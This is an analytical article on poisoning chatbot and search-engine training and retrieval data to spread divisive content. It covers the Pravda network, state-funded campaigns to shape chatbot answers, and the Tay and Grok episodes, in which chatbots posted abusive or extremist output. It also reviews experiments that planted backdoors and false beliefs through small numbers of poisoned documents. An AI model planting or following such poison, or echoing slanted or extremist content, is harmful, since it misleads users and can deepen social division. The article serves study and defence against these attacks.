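# Training-data poisoning of search engines and chatbots to amplify divisive content

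## How search engines and chatbots learn, and where poison can enter

Training-data poisoning means deliberately placing material in the data a computer model learns from to change how the model behaves. The idea is older than chatbots. Researchers first studied it in classifiers, programs that sort things into categories such as spam and ordinary mail, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) traces some of the field's inconsistent vocabulary to that origin. A more recent worry is that poisoning could be used for political ends, now that search engines and chatbots write their own answers. Anyone who could slant those answers on immigration or an election would reach a very large public, and might set parts of it against each other. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its antitrust case against Google, recorded testimony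 that 1.5 billion people use the generated summaries in Google's results.

### A question put to a search engine

When a reader types "Is immigration to blame for high rents?" into Google, much of the work has already been done. Google explains in its guide for site owners that its crawlers, programs that fetch web pages, find new pages by following links from known ones and by using lists that site owners submit. Software then analyses each page, groups pages with similar content, picks one to represent the group and stores the result in a large database called an index. To answer the reader's question, the search engine finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by hundreds of factors, which can include the reader's language and location.

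Outside text enters a search engine when it crawls the web. Anyone can publish a page about rents, but Google does not guarantee that it will crawl or index the page, and low quality is a common reason for leaving one out. Google also groups near-copies, which should limit what a propagandist gains by publishing one article on a hundred sites.

Attackers could also poison the data used to rank search results. The court found that Google trains RankEmbed, an AI model that matches queries to pages by meaning, on part of 70 days of search logs and on scores that human raters give to results. Another component, Navboost, draws on 13 months of users' queries and clicks. False clicks or dishonest ratings would therefore poison a search engine's own training data in the strict sense. A propaganda page that ranks well without corrupting this data is not a case of poisoning, because the ranking model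 is still working as Google trained it.

A search engine may show an AI search summary, which is a generated answer, above the list of results or in place of it. Google's version, AI Overviews, appears only for some queries. A language model condenses the search results into the summary. It also generates related queries, according to Google's advice to site owners on these features. For the question about rents, these might concern housebuilding or migration figures, so a planted page could reach the summary without matching anything the reader typed.

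### The same question put to a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts the next token (a short word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the model, developers feed it an enormous collection of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Most of that text comes from public web pages. Google uses pages from its own crawl, while many other training sets start from Common Crawl, a public web archive. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training set.

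Developers filter out duplicates, spam and junk from crawled data before training a model on it. An expert witness in the Google case described one corpus whose builders kept only 0.14% of the open data.

Developers next fine-tune the pretrained model into an assistant that answers questions, using smaller, chosen sets of examples and preference ratings. The outside material at this stage is the examples people write and the ratings they give. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, points out that developers may gather this data from many participants, any of whom could submit something slanted.

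A model built this way has no information about events after its training data ends. Many chatbots therefore use retrieval, fetching pages when a user asks a question and adding them to the model's input. A Microsoft witness told the court that such products treat search results as fact, so the quality of the results directly affects the quality of the answer. Google uses a shortened search, FastSearch, for its Gemini models. FastSearch relies on RankEmbed's signals, retrieves fewer documents than ordinary Search and returns lower-quality results. Poisoned clicks could, in principle, change which pages a chatbot draws on. They would not reach Gemini's pretraining, because Google does not use click data there.

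The developer also adds a fixed block of instructions at the start of every conversation, before the user's question. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) call this the pre-prompt in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*. It sets out what kinds of answer the model should give and what it should avoid.

### Four causes of the same slant

If a chatbot blames immigrants for high rents with far more confidence than the evidence allows, one possible cause is training-data poisoning, in which somebody plants text, examples or ratings that build the slant into the model's weights. NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* uses a wider definition that includes any tampering with the training process. NIST's definition fits propaganda better, because a propagandist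 can publish text but does not normally have access to a company's training code.

In retrieval poisoning, an attacker publishes slanted pages that the system fetches when it answers, which slants the answer without changing the model's weights. People often conflate this with training-data poisoning under the name "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with propaganda so that language models either learn it or retrieve it. The term became associated with the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites. Claims about that network are hard to assess without knowing whether they concern training or retrieval.

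The developer may also have steered the model on purpose, through the pre-prompt or its choice of training data. That is not poisoning, because no outsider has interfered. Such steering can still be hard to attribute. Sadeddine and colleagues distinguish the firm that builds a model from the firm that offers it to the public, and both may have contributed to the instructions.

A model can also pick up a slant without anyone intending it, for example if most of what the web contains about immigration leans one way. State-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet prints it, is harder to classify. A government may write such text only for its own citizens and slant a foreign chatbot by accident. The effect on the model's weights could be the same as if the government had intended it, but calling it "poisoning" requires evidence of intent.

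These causes look alike to users. Himabindu Lakkaraju, a Harvard Business School professor, told Samuel Greengard for the Communications of the ACM article *When LLMs Learn to Lie* that chatbot users see only what the system shows them, whereas people using a search engine can scroll through the results and compare them.

Some causes are much easier to undo than others. A company can block a bad page at once and keep it out of the next answer, since retrieval, as NIST notes, allows a system's information to be updated without retraining. A developer can edit its pre-prompt if it dislikes the effect. Correcting a slant in the weights requires further training. Retraining on an updated dataset takes weeks or months, an expert told the court, and it is expensive. Graf and colleagues warn that cleaning up after poisoned pretraining may mean starting from scratch. Cheaper repairs include more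 fine-tuning and machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing the influence of chosen training examples. But unlearning requires knowing which examples to remove. NIST considers poisoned data very hard to find in a large corpus, and unintended bias may not come from any particular documents.

### Triggers, rates and voids

Poisoning can be triggered or untriggered. Triggered poisoning, also called a backdoor, changes a model's answers only when the question contains a certain word or topic. It is harder to find by chance, since a tester who never uses the trigger sees a normal model. Untriggered poisoning shifts the answers on a subject for every user. It seems more useful for political influence because ordinary people will not type a secret phrase, although a trigger can also be as common as a politician's name.

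The poison rate is the share of the training text that the attacker supplied. Researchers can measure it in documents or tokens, and the two rates may differ widely. The planted texts that Graf and colleagues tested averaged 37.5 words, so a page that contains one counts as a poisoned document even though nearly all of its tokens may be unpoisoned.

The share of poisoned text may not be the right quantity to consider. Developers commonly train larger models on more text, at around 20 tokens per parameter (a model weight). A model with 13 billion parameters would therefore need 260 billion tokens, and a poison rate of 0.1% would require 260 million tokens of planted text, a large amount to get past a filter. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch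 and found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. About 250 were enough to install a backdoor at any of these sizes. Their pretraining experiments used a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes a model's output useless when a trigger appears. The figure of 250 may not apply to divisive content, because they did not measure political slant or division between groups, and an opinion shift that works without a trigger has to compete with everything else the model has learned on the subject.

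That competition is weakest in a data void, a subject with so little reliable material that unreliable pages dominate the results. Voids can matter in training as well as in retrieval. As the court found, language models are reasonably accurate on things that appear often in their data and struggle with obscure ones, which suggests that planted text on an obscure subject would influence them more easily. Graf and colleagues raise the same concern about languages with little text online, but they haven't tested it. There is disagreement about how far voids, rather than deliberate grooming, explain the propaganda in chatbots' answers.

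### False answers and divisive answers

Divisive content tends to raise hostility between groups or lead them to rely on different facts. The hostility is called affective polarisation, which means dislike of people on the other political side, as distinct from disagreement over policy. Two neighbours can disagree about rent control for years and stay friendly. Fragmentation is the loss of shared facts and sources between groups. It can happen without ill feeling if each group stops seeing the other's news.

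Divisive content is different from false content. One answer to the earlier question about immigration and rents might date a housing law ten years too early. A fact-check would catch the error, but nobody will think worse of their neighbours because of it. Another answer might consist only of six genuine quotations in which politicians of one party insult the other party's voters. Readers may well come away angrier at the other side, though a fact-check would find nothing wrong.

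The difference matters for reading the experiments, because most of them measure something narrower than division. Graf and colleagues, for instance, tested whether planted text had shifted their models by measuring how often a model preferred one company to a rival, such as Boeing to Airbus. The same method might be able to plant contempt for a political party, but they did not try this, and a model's general lean towards one party would still not show that readers had come to dislike each other.

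### The chain from planted text to a divided society

Poisoning can divide a society only if a series of events all happen. The table lists each event with the kind of study that can test whether it happens.

| Condition | What tests it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plants the text | Case reports on campaigns and the people behind them | Whether any model learned from it |
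| The text enters a training set | Searches of real training sets; simulations of crawling and filtering | Whether it had any effect there |
| It shifts the model | Laboratory poisoning, with a clean model for comparison | Whether a company's far larger model would respond alike |
| The shift survives later training | Laboratory poisoning that continues through fine-tuning | Whether a company's own fine-tuning would remove it |
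| It appears in answers to ordinary questions | Audits, which put a fixed set of questions to a deployed system and score the answers | Why the system gave those answers |
| The answers change readers | Experiments that give some people slanted answers and others neutral ones | Whether the change lasts outside the experiment |
| The distance between groups widens | Surveys and models of a whole society | How much of the change came from AI answers |

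Each condition depends on the ones above it, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the seven had a 50% chance of holding once the previous ones held, all seven would hold less than 1% of the time. The 50% figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured all seven probabilities for a single campaign.

Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability of text planted as a comment on someone else's web page, which is the chance that the text survives crawling, extraction and filtering and ends up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of sampled pages. Software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters of one openly published pipeline. Multiplying these rates gives an inclusion probability of about 0.13%, so a propagandist who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try nearly 200,000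 pages.

The study compares its 0.13% figure with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. This comparison somewhat overstates the attack's reach, because it assumes that an attacker tries every page in the crawl. The tests also used archived copies rather than live sites, so they could not capture every defence that a real site might have.

The largest model in their training experiments had 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Poisoning 0.1% of its training tokens raised its preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean data, that preference fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model fine-tuned the same way. Because fine-tuning removed most of the shift, a result from a pretrained model alone is weak evidence about the finished assistant.

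Retrieval poisoning requires fewer steps because it doesn't involve a training set or later training. A system must fetch the planted page, and the content must then have the same effects on readers and groups. If an audit finds propaganda in a chatbot's answers, either kind of poisoning could explain it, unless the auditors can establish whether the system was searching the web at the time.

Poisoning widens the gap in opinion between groups only if the groups receive different answers or react differently to the same one. One side might accept a slant, for example, while the other takes offence or stops using the system. A slant that needs no trigger reaches every user, and if it moved all of them the same way, opinion would shift but the gap would stay the same.

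## Recorded attempts to steer what chatbots say

The best-known early case of outsiders taking control of what a chatbot said is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft gave Tay the voice of a young American and wanted it to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and antisemitic abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised that week and said some users had exploited a weakness in the system in a coordinated attack.

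The evidence that Tay was a case of data poisoning is thin, though people often cite it as one. Some of the worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user told it to say, which involves no learning. Others appeared without such a command and may have drawn on earlier conversations. Lee did not say what the weakness was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the users had changed the model or only its next reply.

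The weights of current chatbots do not normally change during a conversation, so anyone who wants to influence the answers other people get has to put text where a crawler or search tool will find it. The Pravda network is the largest operation that may be doing this.

### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes at least 193 sites that at first covered local news in Russia and Ukraine. They began to target occupied Ukrainian territory the day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and later targeted Western countries that supported Ukraine. The sites only reposted material from Russian news agencies, the Russian government and pro-Russian public figures, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network*.

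In a follow-up report, VIGINUM (2024) traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea whose founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had run news sites since at least 2013. VIGINUM suspected that TigerWeb might be working for someone else but could not determine who. The EU sanctioned the company and its founder in 2025.

Counts of the sites vary, partly because the name Pravda covers only the part of the operation aimed at foreign audiences and partly because one site can have several web addresses. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, counted 97 distinct sites at 182 addresses in early 2025. Most target a country, but some target NATO, Emmanuel Macron or the speakers of a language such as Basque. Sensika's *The Data Behind the Russian “Pravda” Disinformation Network* reports more than 190 sites in dozens of languages.

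The usual figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles in 2024, which Meduza (2025) and others attribute to NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. It matches, and probably comes from, an estimate that the American Sunlight Project had published a week or so earlier in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Researchers picked ten of the 97 sites at random, counted the articles that each published in 48 hours, and scaled the average of 213.4 up to the whole network and a full year. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. The sample also missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined. The researchers counted in January and February 2025, so they measured the network's pace at that time, not its total for 2024.

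Other counts suggest that the estimate of 3.6 million articles a year is the right order of magnitude but somewhat high for 2024. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* gives a total of 5,089,708 articles by 8 August 2025. At the estimated rate, the network would have published about 5.8 million between January 2024 and that date, not counting older articles.

Hardly anyone reads the sites. The one aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. The American Sunlight Project found that the sites linked to 67 Telegram channels, which had a median of eight subscribers. The network's 12 working accounts on X all followed one another and had few other followers.

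### Who the Pravda network is for

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's most likely audience was software, and coined the term "LLM grooming" for the technique. Its researchers noted that the sites have no search function, that scrolling often fails and that the machine translations contain obvious errors. Russian propagandists have spent heavily on human audiences elsewhere, but the operators of these sites make little effort to attract people. Instead, they publish enormous quantities of text, copy it across dozens of sites and optimise the pages for search engines' crawlers. The Project also pointed to the timing, dating the network's creation to February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT.

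It did not present this as proven, and it listed two other motives that could exist alongside grooming. One was to saturate the web so that people, news sites and Wikipedia editors would come across the material. The other was to make claims more believable by exposing readers to them in several places.

The sites' low readership and poor design are weak evidence of grooming, because a cheap automated operation would have both whatever its purpose. The operators may simply have wanted to rank well in search results. VIGINUM (2024) had already documented their search engine optimisation and interpreted it as a way to reach a wide audience. If that was their aim, they mostly failed, judging by the traffic figures.

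DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, reports in *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) that the sites are also used to carry material from sanctioned Russian outlets to readers abroad. The network is well suited to this because relaying material takes many web addresses and no original writing.

The operators may also be inflating their results for whoever pays them. If TigerWeb is a contractor, as VIGINUM suspected, it could report millions of articles in dozens of languages to a client who never checks whether anyone reads them. This would explain why the operators publish so much and neglect readers at least as well as grooming does. This is a guess, because no contract or internal report from TigerWeb is public.

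Elsewhere in its own report, the American Sunlight Project dates the network's founding to early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, dates the operation to 2014. These dates weaken the argument from timing, because the operators cannot have designed the original system for chatbots, though they could have started targeting them later.

Mass copying is also a poor way to get into training data, since developers commonly remove duplicates, though the Project acknowledged that it did not know whether they would do so here. Copies might be more useful for retrieval, where each site is another chance to match a user's question. Sensika's analysis of 643,601 articles found a focus on the former Soviet Union and the Balkans. This suggests an ordinary campaign to influence Russia's neighbours, but it could also suit grooming, because these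 regions' smaller languages may have data voids.

The closest thing to a statement of intent is a remark by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. He told a conference there that more diverse information would have more influence on the training of future AI, The Decoder reported. His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but it is not evidence that he spoke for the network's operators.

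Grooming is therefore a plausible purpose, and possibly one of several. Some later accounts are more confident. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), which found Pravda pages in Common Crawl, calls the network "almost certainly intended" to shape chatbots' responses. But the pages' presence there shows only that a crawler collected them, which would happen to most large websites whatever their owners wanted. An internal document could settle the matter, as could a change to the sites that helped AI crawlers but not people or search engines.

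Chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers in NewsGuard's test, but the test did not examine the network's purpose or measure division. VIGINUM wrote that the French site directly contributes to polarising French-language debate, but so few people visit such sites that any effect would have to come through other channels.

### A fake institute promoted with ChatGPT

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported that the company had disrupted an operation, very likely from Russia, that used ChatGPT as a writing tool. The users asked ChatGPT for social media posts and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. Many of the posts promoted the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. OpenAI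 checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

Most of the posts drew few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. The institute has disputed press coverage of the affair in an unsigned statement.

This case sometimes appears alongside Pravda in discussions of AI and propaganda, but OpenAI did not report any attempt to change what ChatGPT tells other users. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt reports that Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram and found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic websites. This comes closer to poisoning, since such papers could end up in a training set or in a chatbot's search results. But the operators may equally have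 wanted to make the institute look respectable to journalists, and Brandt treats the papers as an attempt to manufacture credibility.

### Governments that pay for influence over answers

Contracts are better evidence of intent than a website's design. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, firms that try to influence American opinion for a foreign government must file their agreements with the Justice Department. In September 2025, Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's 2020 campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered its work for Israel. In its contract, the firm promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Axios reported this clause in *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025), and Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, quoted it in full.

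The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* identified 11 sites with separate names and identities, all carrying a notice that Clock Tower X ran them on behalf of the State of Israel. According to the article, Parscale confirmed to a reporter that he was using the sites to influence search results and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He said that he was correcting false claims and that his filings were public.

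Responsible Statecraft linked the clause to the data used to train GPT models, but Scott Stouffer, founder of the search technology company Market Brew, described the work differently. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), Market Brew built a simulated AI platform to test whether it would draw on the sites. Stouffer said the idea that anyone could influence AI systems directly was a misconception, and that the goal was to make pages more likely to be retrieved when someone asks a question. He is describing an attempt at retrieval poisoning, but the pages are on the open web, so crawlers may also collect them for future training sets.

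Reports of the cost can mislead, because the share of the contract money spent on chatbots is unknown and could be small. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the contract at $46.5 million and presents the sites as a project to influence chatbots. The original contract was worth $6 million and also covered videos, podcasts and social media for young Americans, with a target of 50 million views or other impressions a month. A June filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists much of the later money as seven monthly sums of $4.5 million for "Digital Advertising", with no mention of chatbots. The Intercept (2026) found that contract money also went to a company running a mass texting campaign.

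Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its sites but declined to provide data. When Axios asked ChatGPT a question using language from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either. However, when Drop Site asked a chatbot whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, it answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's sites as its top source, according to Democracy Now!'s *Trump’s Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026). This shows that the chatbot retrieved the site, but not that the site changed the answer, because the chatbot might have said yes without it.

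The New York firm Piro, another contractor for Israel, stated less of its purpose in writing. In August 2026, a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing unsigned reports on Israel and antisemitism, with more than 100 appearing in just over a week. Many of their titles resemble questions to a chatbot, such as "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?" According to a disclosure on the site, Piro distributes the reports for the Israeli government's advertising agency.

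Accounts differ on whether the paperwork reveals an intention to influence AI. Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza*, summarising a Politico investigation, reports that the filed documents do. But Piro's agreement does not state this intention explicitly, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*. The magazine inferred it from the format of the reports and from Piro's advertising, which offers content engineered for the way language models assess credibility. Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the firm's job was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record. The inference is still strong, since Piro was selling this service while it worked for Israel.

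The Jerusalem Post found two work orders from the Israeli government to Piro, totaling $1 million, but could not establish how much of the money went to the institute. When the newspaper asked several chatbots whether the IDF was the most moral army, Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover, while Claude and Gemini did not cite it.

Israel's campaigns aim to persuade, and the published contract terms don't call for dividing Americans. Clock Tower X's contract measures success partly by "sentiment movement" among the people reached. If the campaigns persuaded one group of Americans and angered another, they could widen the divide between them, but nobody has reported measuring that.

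### Grok and changes by the developer

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, showed two of the most extreme political slants on record, and planted training data was not the documented cause of either. On 14 May 2025, it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's pre-prompt without authorisation. The company then published its prompts for outsiders to inspect.

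On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed a software update, separate from the language model, that had been active for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. As a result, Grok echoed extremist views in users' posts. Those posts contributed to the episode, much as users' messages had with Tay, but Grok received them as input for live replies and was following xAI's instructions to imitate them.

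Both explanations come from the company responsible, which had an interest in describing the problem as brief and accidental. But the speed of the repairs supports the explanations, since retraining the model would have taken longer. Someone who saw only Grok's answers on those days could easily have suspected poisoned training data.

xAI could trace the cause because it had access to Grok's instructions and code. Journalists and researchers who study the Pravda network or the Hanover Institute have only the websites, the filings and whatever the chatbots say in reply to their questions. With these they can establish that somebody tried to influence chatbots, and, where a contract or a confession exists, that it was deliberate. To show an effect they would have to know how the same system would have answered if the planted pages had never existed, which requires either the developer's cooperation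 or an experiment with a model of their own.

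## Experiments that poison pretraining data

To test the effect of planted text, researchers train two models from scratch with the same settings and the same data, except that one model's data also includes the planted text. They then ask both models the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the planted text is the cause.

Pretraining is expensive, so most earlier researchers approximated it by fine-tuning a finished model on poisoned examples. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues argued that a model learning from scratch may behave differently. They poisoned the pretraining data and were the first to test whether the effect lasted through later fine-tuning.

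The researchers trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, and was scattered at random through the training set. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. They called an effect persistent if they could still measure it after fine-tuning, even if it was small.

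Three of the study's four attacks used a trigger. The first trigger made the models write gibberish, and after fine-tuning it still did so for up to 100% of prompts. The second made them repeat the text they had been given, which could expose private instructions, and it also still worked after fine-tuning. The third was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. After fine-tuning for safety, it did not make the poisoned models less safe than the clean ones, although it often made their answers incoherent.

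### Planting a preference

The fourth aim, called belief manipulation in the study, requires no trigger and is the most relevant to political influence. A "belief" here means only that a model gives one answer a higher probability than another.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 comparisons between rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Nile or the Yangtze is longer. They chose at random which product the poisoned data would favour, so that the models' existing preferences would not consistently help or hinder the attack. For the factual comparisons, they always favoured the false answer.

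The researchers generated 50 questions about each pair. The planted text was short conversations based on 40 of these questions, in which an assistant always sided with the favoured option. The researchers used the other ten questions to test the model. For each one, they took two ready-made answers, one supporting each option, and calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer. The poisoning succeeded if the answer supporting the favoured option was more probable.

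After fine-tuning, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than the clean models did, for both products and facts. The paper charts the increase but gives no overall number. One fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California and supplied invented areas for both states.

This is good evidence that planted text can shift a general preference and that fine-tuning does not always undo the shift. It is weaker evidence about what users would see, because the score depends only on which of two fixed sentences is more probable, however small the difference, and a chatbot might write neither. The test questions also concerned the same pairs as the planted text, so the study does not show whether a planted preference spreads to related subjects, for example from contempt for one minister to contempt for the whole party.

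The poisoned data also repeated each conversation, probably hundreds of times. The 4,000 conversations (40 for each of 100 pairs), each a few sentences long, had to fill 100 million tokens, or 25,000 tokens per conversation. Deduplication might have removed most of the copies, but the researchers put the text straight into the training set. They expected this kind of poison to pass most filters because it is ordinary English, but they left testing that to others.

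Graf and colleagues tested three of the same product pairs on smaller models, and fine-tuning removed most of the shift. They used different planted texts and different fine-tuning data, and either difference could explain why less of the shift remained.

Printers may be an easy case because fine-tuning data seldom mentions them and so does little to counter the planted preference. Safety training, by contrast, directly opposed the trigger for harmful requests. Fine-tuning a chatbot to be even-handed about politics would similarly oppose a planted political slant. Zhang and colleagues tested no political subjects, so their result may overstate how well such a slant would survive.

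### The 250 documents

Zhang and colleagues tried lower poison rates only for the gibberish trigger, which clearly worked at 0.001% (a million tokens) and above. They tested instilling a preference at only one rate, so the minimum amount of text needed for that is unknown.

Souly and colleagues tested the same gibberish trigger in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models at four sizes, gave larger models proportionally more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. At every size, the trigger failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

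The planted documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The models with 13 billion parameters were trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of their training data. For models with 600 million parameters trained on the standard amount of text, the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times higher, but the trigger worked about equally well in both sizes.

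The two studies' results are consistent when both are converted into tokens. A rate of 0.1% meant 100 million tokens in Zhang and colleagues' training set, roughly 240 times as many as 250 documents contain. But they set that amount for all four aims, and gibberish needed far less, so the difference doesn't show that poisoning is hundreds of times easier than it had seemed a year earlier.

| Planted text | Tokens | Did the trigger produce gibberish? |
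|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% of the training set (Zhang and colleagues) | 100,000 | Not clearly |
| 100 documents (Souly and colleagues) | 168,000 | No |
| 250 documents (Souly and colleagues) | 420,000 | Yes, before fine-tuning |
| 0.001% of the training set (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,000,000 | Yes, after fine-tuning |
| 0.1% of the training set (Zhang and colleagues) | 100,000,000 | Yes, after fine-tuning |

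Some later accounts treat the figure of 250 as a general rule. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites it as a finding that poisoning depends on the number of planted samples rather than their share of the training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful, noting that the planted behaviour was gibberish and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading models.

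Training a model to produce gibberish after a trigger is probably one of the easiest poisoning attacks. The trigger is a string that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so the clean data doesn't teach the model a different way to continue after it. When the attack instead promotes an opinion without a trigger, the poisoned text has to compete with clean text on the same subject.

The 250-document result was also measured before fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic later training. To test how long a related trigger lasted, they resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved copy. This trigger made the model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples, which taught the model to answer German questions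 in English, then cut the trigger's success rate to almost zero.

That last result probably makes defence look easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew what they had planted and trained the model to do the opposite. A company would not know which behaviour to correct.

### Number or share

A fixed number of poisoned documents does not seem to be enough to teach a model every behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger for a harmful action, which is harder to learn than producing gibberish. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the well-known figure of 250, a model with 4 billion parameters carried out the action at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of test prompts. At a poison rate of 0.1%, it did so on 20% of them. Each figure comes from a single training run.

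For some kinds of learning, the material's share of the training data matters regardless of how often the model sees it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and counted how many facts the models memorised. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from them, even after about 3,000 passes over each one. A 410-million-parameter model's accuracy stayed near zero at shares up to 30%, then jumped to 80% when the share reached 40%.

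Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training fills with whatever most reduces prediction errors across the whole mix. Below a certain share of the mix, the biographies reduce those errors less than other data would, so the model does not store them. These thresholds would not apply directly to propaganda, because the experiment used hundreds of thousands of biographies and a slogan takes up far less capacity. The threshold also falls as models grow. But the experiment does show that repeating a claim in the training data does not guarantee that a model will learn it.

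The damage that poison does to a model's overall quality also depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative loss Δ roughly followed the rule

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poison rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. The authors prove that if training responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, a would normally equal 2, so halving the poison rate would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted values were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. This rules out a single conversion from poison rate to damage, even for something as simple as general quality.

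When planted text is meant to change a model's opinion on a subject, the most useful measure may be that text's share of the training data on the subject. Text that makes up a tiny share of a whole training set can still be a large share of the pages that discuss one treatment. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that replacing 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training set with medical misinformation made models more likely to spread medical errors. The attack used no trigger, and its poisoning rate was a hundredth of the one that Zhang and colleagues used for beliefs.

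### Repeated falsehoods

In *Layer of Truth*, first released in October 2025, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) directly varied the share of false statements on a subject. They continued the pretraining of finished Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, as companies do to update a model. The new text consisted entirely of statements about 52 facts, such as the capital of France, written in the style of news reports, forum posts and encyclopedias. Some were true, and the rest gave a plausible wrong answer.

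When 10% of the statements were false, the models favoured the wrong answer in 5–9% of cases. At 50% false they did so in 27–33% of cases, and at 90% or more in over 55%. The paper's abstract gives the last result for "moderate poisoning (50–100%)", but that range is too wide, since at 50% the models favoured the wrong answer in only a minority of cases. True statements had an advantage when true and false ones were equally common, presumably because the models had already learned the true ones.

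The changes tended to come suddenly, after long stretches of training with little change. They carried over to questions in Russian, although there the models more often gave an unclear answer than the planted one. Answers about familiar facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones, the reverse of what one would expect from data voids. However, the training schedule was the same for each fact, whereas on the real web far more true text supports familiar facts.

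The training text contained no ordinary web pages, so these percentages are not poison rates in the usual sense. A company updating its model would include text on thousands of other subjects, and the experiment does not show how much that would dilute the effect. Heavy training on false claims also sharply lowered scores on a test of common sense.

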